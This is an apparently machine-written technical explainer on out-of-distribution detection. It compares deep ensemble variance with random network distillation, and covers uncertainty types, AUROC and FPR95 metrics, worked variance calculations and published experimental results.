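# Deep ensemble variance and random network distillation as uncertainty scores for out-of-distribution detection

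## Out-of-distribution detection and the two scores

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising when an input to a trained model comes from a different distribution than the training data. An input from the same distribution as the training data is called in-distribution. Detection is needed because a neural network returns an output for any input of the right size. For example, a classifier of handwritten digits gives ten probabilities that sum to one whether the image shows a 7, a dog or television static.

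Those probabilities are a poor warning that an input is out of distribution. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a small classifier trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and the predicted digit had an average probability of 91%. Part of the cause is the softmax, the last step of most classifiers, which exponentiates the network's raw outputs before normalising them, so a modest lead of one output over the rest becomes near certainty.

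*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with naming the task and with the usual way of testing for it, which is to train on one dataset and use another as the out-of-distribution (OOD) data. Hendrycks and Gimpel also gave the task its present form as a scoring problem, in which a detector computes a score for each input and flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold. (Their own score, the largest softmax probability, measures confidence, so its sign has to be changed to fit this convention.) Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) point out in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* that there may be infinitely many possible OOD inputs, which makes it hard to train a classifier on examples of both kinds. Deep ensembles and random network distillation avoid this problem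 because they need only in-distribution data for training.

Whoever deploys the model partly decides what counts as "a different distribution". *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), an image benchmark, distinguishes semantic shift, where the image shows a class missing from the training set, from covariate shift, where a known class appears in an altered style or quality. Standard detection tests cover only semantic shift. The benchmark's "full-spectrum" setting adds covariate-shifted images and counts them as in-distribution, so a detector that flags them is penalized. Someone who wants an alarm whenever the camera lens is dirty would count such images as out-of-distribution.

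### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Suppose the digit classifier receives two images, one of a Devanagari numeral and one of a smudged Western digit. The right answer is in doubt for the first because the training data contained no such numerals, and for the second because it could be a 1 or a 7.

The uncertainty about the foreign numeral is epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of data and more data would reduce it. Even a few labelled Devanagari digits would help a lot. The uncertainty about the smudge is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from noise or ambiguity in the label. Ten thousand more smudges of the same shape would establish that some writers meant 1 and others 7, but the next one would be just as uncertain. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference by comparing a coin flip with the question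 of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili might put 50% on each answer in both cases, so you can't tell from the probability which kind of uncertainty is present, even though a dictionary would resolve only the question about the word.

A detector should respond only to the epistemic part. Smudged digits belong to the training distribution, so flagging them is a false alarm. To test for this confusion, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, mixed ordinary MNIST digits with generated digits that have several plausible labels. They treated the mixture as in-distribution and used pictures of clothing as the OOD set. The entropy of the softmax output, which measures how evenly the probabilities spread over the classes, separated clean digits from ambiguous ones, but on the clothing it could be low, high or anywhere between.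 They add that standard benchmarks often hide this fault because their images contain little ambiguity, so a good result on clean MNIST is weak evidence that a score ignores aleatoric uncertainty.

The two kinds of uncertainty are less distinct than the two images suggest. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes that overlap when the model is given one feature but separate when it is given a second. Similarly, a network that also received the order of the pen strokes might classify the smudge easily. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, therefore call the distinction a modelling convention. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) goes further and argues that the two-way view contains contradictions and should be replaced.

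For OOD detection, the most useful correction is to the phrase "more data would reduce", since the data that reduce epistemic uncertainty have to come from the unfamiliar region. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) constructs a case with two possible inputs, 0 and 1. All the training data are at input 0, where the labels are fair coin flips. The label at input 1 equals a hidden bit, which is fixed in advance and doesn't affect the labels at 0. A training set of any size therefore gives no information about the label at 1, while a single labelled observation there settles it. The foreign numeral is at least close to such a case, because another million MNIST digits would teach the classifier almost nothing about Devanagari. A detector's score may therefore rightly stay high on such inputs however large the original training set grows.

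### Where the two scores come from

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed deep ensembles as an easier way to estimate uncertainty than Bayesian neural networks, which learn a probability distribution over weights and require substantial changes to training. A deep ensemble consists of several networks, called members, that have the same architecture and training data but start from different random weights. Five members is the recommended default. Where the data determine the answer, the members should make similar predictions. Elsewhere, each member's prediction still depends on its starting weights, so the predictions vary. The first score is the variance of the predictions across members. Out-of-distribution detection was one of several intended uses, and they tested it by showing a digit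 classifier images of letters. A decade later, Gillis and Trappenberg still call deep ensembles the gold standard for the quality of uncertainty estimates.

Random network distillation (RND) began as an exploration method in reinforcement learning, where a program (the agent) learns by trial and error from rewards. In some video games the rewards lie hundreds of steps apart, and an agent that acts at random rarely reaches one. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) therefore gave the agent a bonus for reaching states unlike those it had already visited. To measure novelty, they froze a randomly initialized network (the target) and trained a second network (the predictor) to reproduce its output on past observations. The predictor's error, called the distillation error, tends to be small on familiar observations and larger on new ones. Some other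 bonuses reward errors in predicting the next observation, which makes them vulnerable to aleatoric uncertainty. An agent with such a bonus would stay in front of a television showing static, because it could never predict the next frame. RND's prediction task has no such noise, because the target's output is a fixed function of its input. To use RND as an OOD detector, one trains the predictor on the model's training inputs and uses the distillation error as the score.

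People substitute RND for an ensemble mainly to save computation. An ensemble of five networks has five times the parameters of one, and it needs five training runs and five forward passes per input. Mukhoti and colleagues cite this as an obstacle to using ensembles in mobile applications. Someone who already has a working classifier can add RND by training one more network; the frozen target needs memory and a forward pass but no training. The predictor also needs no labels, which matters when inputs are plentiful and annotation is expensive. In *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) list exploration, OOD detection and continual learning among the areas where RND has worked in practice. They also give a theoretical reason for the substitution: in infinitely wide networks, the expected distillation error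 matches the ensemble variance up to a constant factor.

Despite this saving, a system that uses RND still needs a separate classifier, because RND does not predict the label. The average of an ensemble's outputs is a classifier, and typically a more accurate one than any single member. RND's distillation error also doesn't indicate whether an unusual feature of the input matters to the classifier's task. For example, a change of paper colour could raise the error on a digit that is still perfectly legible.

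Computing distillation error without labels also has an advantage. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) objects that a score based on a classifier's uncertainty measures doubt about which known label to assign, whereas OOD detection is meant to determine whether the input came from another distribution. An input can come from another distribution and still be easy to label. In the letter test by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, the ensemble members agreed most on the letter "I", which was not in the training set but looks like a 1. This objection applies to ensemble variance by its nature, but not in the same form to distillation error. The predictor may still match the target on an unfamiliar input, depending on how far its imitation generalizes beyond the training data.

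### Measuring a detector

Accuracy is a poor measure of a detector when OOD inputs are rare. If ten inputs in a thousand are OOD, a detector that never flags anything is right 99% of the time. A detector's error rates also depend on its threshold, since lowering it catches more OOD inputs but raises more false alarms. Hendrycks and Gimpel addressed both problems by using the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of OOD inputs caught against the share of in-distribution inputs wrongly flagged as the threshold varies. The area under it equals the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random in-distribution input. A detector no better than chance has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1.

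For example, suppose four in-distribution inputs score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and three OOD inputs score 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. Pairing each in-distribution input with each OOD input gives 4 × 3 = 12 pairs.

- The OOD input at 0.4 outscores three of the four in-distribution inputs; it loses to the one at 0.6.
- The OOD input at 0.7 outscores all four.
- So does the one at 0.9.

Eleven of the 12 pairs stand in the right order, and the AUROC is 11/12, or 0.917. (By the usual convention a tie would count as half a pair.)

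The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so multiplying all seven by a thousand or taking their logarithms would leave it at 0.917. We can therefore use it to compare ensemble variance and distillation error without converting their unrelated units. A score can also be useful even if its absolute values look absurd. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiment, noise images received 91% confidence but were separable from real digits with an AUROC of 0.90, because the network was usually even more confident about the digits.

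A deployed detector runs at one threshold, but the AUROC averages over many that nobody would choose. The common companion measure, FPR95, is the share of in-distribution inputs wrongly flagged when the threshold catches 95% of OOD inputs. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) defines it this way. In the worked case, catching 95% of three OOD inputs means catching all three, so the threshold must lie just below 0.4. That threshold wrongly flags one of the four in-distribution inputs, the one at 0.6, so FPR95 is 25%.

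FPR95 often looks much worse than the AUROC of the same detector. Hendrycks and colleagues report that the largest-softmax-probability score, for a classifier of small colour photographs (the CIFAR-10 dataset), reached an average AUROC of 0.893 and an FPR95 of 34.9%. If one input in a hundred is OOD, such a detector would catch 95 of the 100 OOD inputs among 10,000 and raise about 3,450 false alarms, or about 36 for each correct one. The two measures can also rank detectors differently, though perhaps not often. In *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning, the same detector scored best on both measures for eight of nine kinds of anomaly.

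The name FPR95 is also used for a second definition, with the classes reversed. Liang and colleagues, whose paper is often cited for the measure, treat in-distribution inputs as the positive class, so their false-positive rate is the share of OOD inputs accepted when the detector accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. For the seven scores above, this definition puts the threshold just above 0.6, accepts the OOD input at 0.4, and gives 33% instead of 25%. It has the practical advantage that the threshold can be set from in-distribution data alone. But *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) found that papers in the field cite one another while switching between the two definitions without saying so. FPR95 figures from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same definition, whereas the AUROC is the same whichever class counts as positive.

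## Computing the variance of a deep ensemble

To compute the variance of a deep ensemble, one trains M networks on the same data, runs each on the new input, and measures how widely their predictions spread. Training is much the same for every task, but the measurement depends on whether each network predicts a number (regression) or a set of probabilities (classification).

### Training the members

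Lakshminarayanan and colleagues train each member to predict a probability distribution over the possible labels, using a loss based on a proper scoring rule. A scoring rule assigns a score to a predicted distribution based on the label that occurs. The rule is proper if only the true distribution has the best expected score.

Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time and a network predicts heads with probability p. The logarithmic score is the log of the probability the network assigned to the actual outcome. Its expected value is 0.7 log p + 0.3 log(1 − p), which is highest when p equals the true probability, 0.7. If the score were the probability itself, its expected value would be 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p. This is highest at p = 1, so a network trained to maximize it would learn to predict heads with certainty.

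Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is the negative of the logarithmic score, so most classifiers already meet the requirement. Regression networks usually don't, because they minimise squared error and output a single number rather than a distribution.

The members differ only in their random seeds. As *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) explains, the seed determines the initial weights and the order of the training examples. If a script resets the seed to the same value before each run, the M networks will be nearly identical and the variance will be close to zero everywhere.

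The original method optionally includes adversarial training, which shifts each training input by 1% of the input's range in the direction that most increases the loss, then trains on both the original and shifted inputs. This helped on MNIST at every ensemble size. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the benefit shrank as the ensemble grew, and on the regression benchmarks it made no significant difference. *Fast and Reliable Uncertainty Quantification with Neural Network Ensembles* (Thuy and Benoit, 2024), which compares ensembles for sorting industrial parts, describes the method without adversarial training.

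Many older ensembles, including random forests, train each member on a different bootstrap sample, made of N random draws with replacement from the N training examples. The chance that a given example appears at least once is 1 − (1 − 1/N)^N, or about 63% when N is large. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bootstrapping made their results worse. They argue that it suits models that would otherwise come out identical, such as those whose training problem is convex and easy to solve exactly. Neural networks reach different local optima from different starting weights, so they have less need for the extra variety, and bootstrapping would leave each one without about 37% of the training examples.

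Because every member trains on the full training set, the ensemble variance measures only what *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2021) calls procedural variability, the variation caused by randomness in training. It doesn't measure how much the predictions would change if we collected a different training set of the same size.

Five members is the default because larger ensembles improve predictions only slightly more. When Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained ensembles on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes, the error rate fell from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten. Five members thus achieved about 88% of the improvement that ten did, both in error rate and in negative log-likelihood, which also penalises misplaced confidence. Gillis and Trappenberg still describe five as the common choice. But these figures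 measure the quality of the averaged prediction, and a stable variance may require more members.

### Regression

For regression, each member has two outputs, a mean μ and a noise variance σ². The label is assumed to be a draw from a Gaussian with that mean and variance, which gives a training example with label y the loss

½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²) + constant.

The log term penalises a large predicted variance, while the other term penalises errors that are large relative to that variance. If the member misses the label by 0.2, the loss is lowest at σ² = 0.04, the square of the error. Without the constant, the loss is −1.11 at that point, −0.30 at σ² = 0.01 and −0.79 at σ² = 0.16. A network can't predict each individual error, so it learns the average squared error over many similar examples. To keep σ² positive, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues pass the raw output through the softplus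 function, log(1 + eˣ), and add a small constant such as 10⁻⁶.

This loss can leave parts of the data poorly fitted. Its gradient with respect to the mean is (μ − y)/σ², so examples with a large predicted variance have less influence on training. If the network fits a region badly at first, it predicts a large variance there, which slows improvement of the mean. Gillis and Trappenberg point to β-NLL, a reweighted version of the loss, as a correction.

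The ensemble's combined prediction is an equal mixture of the M Gaussians. The mixture's mean, μ̄, is the average of the members' means, and its variance is

(1/M) Σ (σₘ² + μₘ²) − μ̄².

The average of the μₘ² minus μ̄² equals the average squared distance of the means from μ̄. The formula can therefore be split in two:

total predictive variance = (1/M) Σ σₘ² + (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ̄)².

The average of the σₘ² is the mean noise variance that the members predict, an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. The average of the (μₘ − μ̄)² is the ensemble variance, an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. The table applies the formula to three inputs, using an ensemble of five members that all predict the same noise variance at a given input.

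| Input | Members' means | Noise variance | Ensemble variance | Total predictive variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 2.2, 1.9, 2.1, 1.8 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| B | 3.5, 0.5, 2.0, 5.0, −1.0 | 0.04 | 4.5 | 4.54 |
| C | 2.0, 2.2, 1.9, 2.1, 1.8 | 5 | 0.02 | 5.02 |

The ensemble predicts 2.0 for every input. At A, the members' means differ from 2.0 by 0, 0.2, −0.1, −0.2 and 0.1. The squares of these differences add up to 0.10, and dividing by the five members gives a variance of 0.02. At B, the squared differences add up to 22.5, so the variance is 4.5. Input C has the same means as A, but the members predict very high label noise there.

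An OOD detector should use the ensemble variance, which singles out B. The total predictive variance is highest for C, even though the members agree on C. The total is the right quantity for stating how far the actual label may lie from the prediction.

Heiss, Weissteiner and colleagues (2022) stress in *NOMU* that a network's estimate of data noise can't serve as an estimate of its model uncertainty, so the members' noise outputs can't replace the variance between their predictions. The network learns its noise estimate σ² from errors on the training data, and far from those data σ² is an extrapolation like any other output. Some ensembles have members with no noise output, which leaves only the variance between predictions. One example is the ensemble in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which approximates computationally demanding engineering simulations. The paper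 cautions against reading the ensemble's spread as the total predictive uncertainty or as a calibrated error interval. The missing noise term does no harm when the spread is used to rank inputs by unfamiliarity.

Implementations differ in whether they divide the sum of squares by M or by M − 1. The mixture formula uses M. *Uncertainty in AI-driven Monte Carlo simulations* (2025) uses M − 1 to correct for the members' means lying closer to their own average than to the average of an unlimited ensemble. With five members, dividing by M − 1 makes every variance 1.25 times as large, so input A would have 0.025 instead of 0.02. The AUROC stays the same because the factor is the same for all inputs, but a fixed threshold chosen with one divisor is wrong for the other. It is easy to mix the two by accident because NumPy's variance function divides by M by default and PyTorch's divides by M − 1.

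A more serious mistake is to confuse the variance of the members with the variance of their average. If one trained many five-member ensembles, the variance of their averaged predictions would be about a fifth of the variance of single members. The variance of the average tends to zero as M grows, however unfamiliar the input, whereas the ensemble variance converges to a fixed value for each input. For an ensemble of fixed size, the two differ by a constant factor, so they rank inputs identically. But someone who divides by M and then compares ensembles of different sizes will wrongly conclude that the larger one is more certain.

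### Classification

Each member of a classifier ensemble outputs a vector of probabilities, and the ensemble's prediction is the average of these vectors. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) still describes this as the standard procedure. The average should be over probabilities because averaging the raw outputs before the softmax changes the confidence, as Gillis and Trappenberg note. For example, if two members assign probabilities of 0.99 and 0.50 to a class, the average probability is 0.745, but averaging the raw outputs and then applying the softmax gives 0.909.

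There are three common ways to turn the members' probabilities into a score.

- The ensemble variance is the average squared distance of the members' probabilities from their mean. It has one value per class, and one can sum or average over classes.
- The predictive entropy is the entropy of the averaged prediction.
- The mutual information is the predictive entropy minus the average entropy of the individual members.

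The table compares them for a two-class problem with four members. Entropies are in nats (natural logarithm), and the variance is for one class.

| Members' probabilities for class 1 | Variance | Mutual information | Predictive entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| all at 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| two at 0.99, two at 0.01 | 0.240 | 0.637 | 0.693 |
| two at 0.55, two at 0.45 | 0.0025 | 0.005 | 0.693 |
| two at 0.07, two at 0.01 | 0.0009 | 0.013 | 0.168 |

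The averaged prediction of a four-member ensemble is 0.5 both when all four members output 0.5 and when two output 0.99 and two output 0.01. The predictive entropy is therefore log 2 = 0.693 in both cases, although every member is uncertain in the first, while in the second every member is confident and two must be wrong. Mutual information distinguishes the cases because it is the predictive entropy minus the members' average entropy. A member that outputs 0.5 has an entropy of 0.693, so the mutual information in the first case is 0. A member that outputs 0.99 or 0.01 has an entropy of 0.056, so the mutual information in the second case is 0.637. Thuy and Benoit use similar four-member examples to argue that total uncertainty alone is insufficient to describe an ensemble's predictions.

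Predictive entropy therefore measures total uncertainty. Its fault as an OOD score is that it is also high for familiar inputs with uncertain labels, as Mukhoti and colleagues demonstrated with ambiguous digits. Its advantage over variance and mutual information is that it is high when every member makes the same uncertain prediction on an unfamiliar input, while the other two scores are zero.

Variance and mutual information both measure disagreement, but they can rank inputs differently. In the last two rows of the table, the variance is higher for the members at 0.55 and 0.45, and the mutual information is higher for those at 0.07 and 0.01. With two classes and only slight disagreement, mutual information is approximately the variance divided by 2p̄(1 − p̄), where p̄ is the averaged probability. The divisor is small when p̄ is near 0 or 1, so mutual information gives more weight to disagreement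 about whether an unlikely class is possible at all, while a given gap between two members produces the same variance wherever it occurs.

Gillis and Trappenberg report a criticism by Wimmer and colleagues that mutual information can stay low when members give spread-out but different distributions. For example, the members at 0.55 and 0.45 split evenly over which class is more likely, but their mutual information is only 0.005. Mutual information also cannot exceed log M, which is 1.61 nats for five members. Small ensembles can reach that limit on problems with many classes.

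One alternative compares the members in pairs by their Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. This is more sensitive to disagreement, but it has no upper bound, so one member that gives a class almost zero probability can dominate the score. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a related measure that is symmetric and bounded, avoids this problem but is less sensitive. Both need about M² comparisons per input. Gillis and Trappenberg conclude that the best measure for OOD detection depends on the ensemble and the kind of shift, so it has to be found by experiment. Variance has an advantage for a comparison with RND because it is the quantity used in the theoretical result of Zanger and colleagues.

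Comparing published results also requires checking how each paper defines its terms. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions* (2025) uses "predictive variance" for the mutual information, which is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the members' average entropy. It uses "predictive entropy" for the members' average entropy. For the two members at 0.99 and two at 0.01, the usual definitions give a predictive variance of 0.240 and a predictive entropy of 0.693, but this paper's formulas give 0.637 and 0.056.

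### What the original experiments tested

Deep ensembles are known as OOD detectors partly because of experiments by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, who mainly used predictive entropy as the score, not variance. In one experiment, they trained a network with three hidden layers on MNIST digits and tested it on images of letters from NotMNIST. In another, they trained a convolutional network on the house numbers in SVHN and tested it on the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10. In a harder one, they trained on the dogs in ImageNet and tested on its other classes.

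They compared the first two ensembles with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a single network several times with random units switched off each time. On digits, both methods had low entropy, as they should. On letters, the ensemble's entropy rose much faster with the number of members, while Monte Carlo dropout still made confident predictions for some of the images. The SVHN result was similar. In the ImageNet test, which had no dropout comparison, uncertainty about the unseen classes also improved with ensemble size.

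These results are indirect evidence that the members disagreed about the letters. Predictive entropy is the members' average entropy plus a mutual information term, which measures their disagreement. All members come from the same training procedure, so adding more doesn't change their average entropy in expectation. A rise in average predictive entropy with ensemble size must therefore come from the mutual information. The experiments can't establish how well a threshold on disagreement alone would have separated letters from digits. The paper presents its results as histograms and gives no AUROC.

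They also ran a test closer to deployment, on a mixture of digits and letters. They kept only the predictions whose confidence exceeded a threshold and measured their accuracy. Every prediction on a letter counts as an error, so accuracy stays high only if the letters fall below the threshold. Monte Carlo dropout had low accuracy even at high thresholds, and the ensembles did considerably better. Confidence was the largest averaged probability, so this result also concerns total uncertainty.

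The paper did test raw variance in regression, on a toy problem with 20 training points from the curve y = x³ plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation 3. The variance of the predictions from five networks trained on squared error was a poor estimate of uncertainty, worse than the estimate from a single network that learned a noise variance. Combining five networks that each learned a noise variance improved the estimates further, especially away from the training points.

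Results on real datasets were similar. On the Boston housing data, the negative log-likelihood (lower is better) was 17.28 for five squared-error networks, 2.55 for a single network with a learned noise variance, and 2.41 for five such networks. The squared-error networks were no worse at predicting the prices themselves. On a dataset of songs labelled by release year, intervals based on the raw variance contained only 20% of the labels when they were meant to contain 80%. On data from a naval propulsion plant, however, the raw variance did about as well as the learned one.

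These results are not evidence against using raw variance as an OOD score. The benchmarks measured how well the predicted distribution covered labels on familiar data, where noise is often the main source of error and the ensemble members should agree. Leaving the noise out of the variance makes prediction intervals too narrow, but the variance can still be higher on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, which is enough for OOD detection.

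### How noisy the variance is

An ensemble of five gives only five samples from the range of predictions that different seeds could have produced. Someone who retrained the ensemble with new seeds would get a different variance for the same input. If the members' outputs are independent Gaussian draws, (M − 1)s²/v follows a chi-squared distribution with M − 1 degrees of freedom, where s² is the estimated variance (with divisor M − 1) and v is the variance of an unlimited ensemble. That distribution has mean M − 1 and variance 2(M − 1). The standard deviation of the estimate, relative to the true value, is therefore

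√(2/(M − 1)).

| Members | Relative standard deviation | Central 95% of estimates, as a multiple of the true variance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 0.03 to 3.7 |
| 5 | 71% | 0.12 to 2.8 |
| 10 | 47% | 0.30 to 2.1 |
| 20 | 32% | 0.47 to 1.7 |
| 50 | 20% | 0.64 to 1.4 |

Two separately trained five-member ensembles can give variance estimates that differ by a factor of ten at the same input. Reducing the relative standard deviation of the estimate to 10% would take 201 members. Running the same members again doesn't help, because a trained network gives the same output each time.

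The effect of ensemble size on detection depends on how much the true variances differ. Suppose that every in-distribution input has the same true variance, every OOD input has twice as much, and outputs are independent from one input to the next. An unlimited ensemble would separate the two groups perfectly, but the expected AUROC is 0.74 with five members and 0.86 with eleven. If the OOD inputs have ten times the variance, five members already give 0.98. A small ensemble may therefore be adequate for inputs very unlike the training data, but miss much of the available signal for inputs only slightly unlike it.

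The formula is approximate because real outputs are not exactly Gaussian. The general expression is √(2/(M − 1) + κ/M), where κ is the excess kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are that equals zero for a Gaussian. If members occasionally make wild predictions, so that κ is 3, the relative standard error for five members rises from 71% to 105%. For class probabilities, the error can be larger or smaller than the Gaussian value because they are bounded between 0 and 1. When the model has several outputs that vary independently, averaging their variances reduces the noise.

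This noise seems to have affected the regression results of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues. They report negative log-likelihood, which divides the squared error by the predicted variance, so it becomes very large when five networks happen to predict nearly the same wrong value. Under the Gaussian assumption, the average of one over the estimated variance should fall by roughly 40% when the ensemble grows from five members to ten. For networks trained on squared error, the reported loss fell by 39% on the housing data, 44% on the concrete data and 38% on the power plant data. The match is rough, because the loss has another term and the error bars are wide. But accuracy can't explain the drop, since the ten networks predicted no better than the five.

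*Predicting small molecules solubilities on endpoint devices using deep ensemble neural networks* (2023) shows a related pattern when the ensemble grows from four to ten members. The mean epistemic variance across test molecules stayed roughly the same, but the upper tail of its distribution got shorter. The paper treats this as a reduction in uncertainty. For the ensemble variance, sampling noise is a simpler explanation, because a noisier estimate of the same quantity produces more extreme values without changing the average much. A detector's threshold is usually set on the tail, so with four members it would partly reflect chance agreement and disagreement among the networks.

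A developer can check how much chance affects a detector by training ten networks and computing the AUROC for each of the 252 subsets of five. The subsets share members, so the spread of the results will somewhat understate the variation between ensembles trained from scratch.

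## What disagreement between members detects and misses

An ensemble with unlimited members would have no sampling noise, but its variance would still measure only how much a prediction depends on the random seed. Using this variance as an OOD score assumes that the seed affects predictions on unfamiliar inputs but has little effect on familiar ones.

### Why members trained on the same data disagree

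A model with two weights shows the mechanism. Suppose five members each predict w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, every training input has x₂ = 0, and the label is always 3x₁. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the input it multiplies, so in every member w₁ converges to 3 and w₂ stays at its random starting value. Suppose the starting values of w₂ are 0.5, −1.2, 0.3, 0.9 and −0.5.

At the familiar input (2, 0), all five members predict 6, so the variance is zero. At (2, 1) they predict 6.5, 4.8, 6.3, 6.9 and 5.5, with a variance of 0.57, and at (2, 10) the variance is 57. Adding a million training examples with x₂ = 0 would not change these predictions, but a single example with a nonzero x₂ would give every member the same w₂.

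Training data rarely leave a weight in a deep network completely unconstrained, but many different combinations of weights fit the same training set, and the random seed determines which one training reaches. Gillis and Trappenberg, citing work by Fort and colleagues, explain that networks with different seeds settle in separate low-loss regions with high loss between them. Methods that save compute by deriving several members from one training run usually stay within one region, so their members are more alike than separately trained networks. BatchEnsemble members share most of their weights, compute nearly the same function, and detect OOD inputs poorly.

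### From disagreement to novelty

The argument for using disagreement as an OOD score has three steps.

1. Where the training data determine the answer, the members agree.
2. Where the data leave the answer open, the members disagree.
3. The data determine the answer for in-distribution inputs and leave it open for OOD inputs.

If all three held, disagreement would identify OOD inputs exactly.

The safest claim is that members agree where the data determine the answer. Training forces them to agree on the training examples, and networks that generalize well also agree on most similar inputs. The main exception is a member whose training failed, which may disagree with the others everywhere. Otherwise, high variance shows that the data did not determine the answer under this training procedure, since members trained the same way on the same data gave different answers.

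The claim that members disagree wherever the data leave the answer open is much weaker, because members share training settings as well as data. One common setting is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In the two-weight model, the data keep w₁ close to 3, but nothing opposes the shrinkage of w₂. After long training, every member has w₂ near 0 and predicts about 6 at (2, 1). The variance there is close to zero, although no training example bears on the answer.

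Classifiers can share a bias in the same way. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* gives the example of a network that has learned only to tell cars from trucks. It may confidently label a dog as a truck if the dog shares some of the features that separate trucks from cars, because its training did not reward learning what distinguishes dogs from vehicles. Ensemble members have the same architecture and task, so they may all learn the same features and agree on "truck".

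An image near the boundary between two known classes can make ensemble members disagree even though it comes from the training distribution. Members can also agree on an OOD input that is easy to label, such as the letter "I", which an ensemble trained on digits classified as a 1. High variance is therefore evidence that the label is uncertain, but not necessarily that the input is unfamiliar, and low variance is not evidence that the input is familiar.

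### Mutual information against single-network entropy

In *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Xia and Bouganis (2022) trained five ResNet-50 networks, a standard image classifier, on 200 ImageNet classes. They tested them on nine OOD sets, including images from similar ImageNet classes, nature photographs from iNaturalist, textures, microscope images of colorectal cancer and random noise. The table gives averages over all nine.

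| Score | Networks | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 1 | 0.860 | 62.1% |
| Energy | 1 | 0.886 | 47.7% |
| Mutual information | 5 | 0.835 | 78.8% |
| Predictive entropy | 5 | 0.882 | 58.0% |
| Average member entropy | 5 | 0.881 | 57.5% |
| Average member energy | 5 | 0.902 | 43.4% |

Mutual information, the only score in the table that measures disagreement alone, did worst. It performed worse than the entropy of a single network, even though it uses five. On iNaturalist, for example, its FPR95 was 90.1%, against 59.2% for single-network entropy.

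Xia and Bouganis explain this by arguing that members have limited room to disagree when each is already uncertain. Suppose a two-member ensemble receives a photograph of a dog that could be a husky or a malamute, both known breeds. One member gives husky 90% and malamute 10%, and the other gives the reverse. When the ensemble then receives an image of an unknown object, each member spreads its probability evenly over ten classes, and five of those classes are the same for both members.

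| Input | Predictive entropy | Mutual information | Variance, summed over classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known dog | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Unknown object | 2.65 | 0.35 | 0.025 |

The members' predictions for the unknown object are very uncertain, and predictive entropy ranks it far above the dog. Mutual information ranks it slightly below the dog. The variance of class probabilities does even worse in this example, scoring the dog 13 times as high as the unknown object. The variance of the outputs before the softmax doesn't have this limit. Xia and Bouganis didn't include either variance in their comparison.

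Disagreement becomes less useful as each member gets better at expressing uncertainty about OOD inputs. An informal note by Andreas (2021) had already pointed out that if every member learned to give uniform predictions on OOD inputs, as one would want from a single network, their disagreement would vanish. The experiment also showed the opposite case. Mutual information was the best score on ImageNet-O, whose images were chosen because a trained ResNet classifies them confidently and wrongly. Xia and Bouganis suggest that the members were individually confident on these images, so they could still disagree.

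Ensembles still improved detection when the score did not measure disagreement. Averaging the members' entropies lowered FPR95 from 62.1% to 57.5%. Xia and Bouganis explain this by treating each network as a separate OOD detector. The detectors make different mistakes, and averaging their scores cancels some of them, just as averaging predictions improves classification. The ensemble's classification error was 16.3%, compared with 19.0% for an average member.

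If that explanation is right, averaging a better single-network score should give a better detector. Energy is the negative log of the summed exponentials of the raw outputs, so it is very low when at least one output is large. Energy averaged over five members had the lowest FPR95 in the comparison, as the explanation predicts. But the energy of one network already beat every softmax-based score from five, so someone who now thresholds the entropy of a single network may gain more by switching to energy than by training four more networks.

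A more recent benchmark is more favourable to ensembles. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, a software package for uncertainty estimation, scored each method by its epistemic uncertainty, using a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Deep ensembles had a clearly higher AUROC, averaged over three runs, than the single-network baseline on iNaturalist and the texture images. This conflicts less directly with the earlier result than it may seem to, because a measure of epistemic uncertainty need not be mutual information, and a single network has no members to disagree, so its baseline needs another score. The number of in-distribution classes also differed.

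### Whether one larger network gives the same benefit

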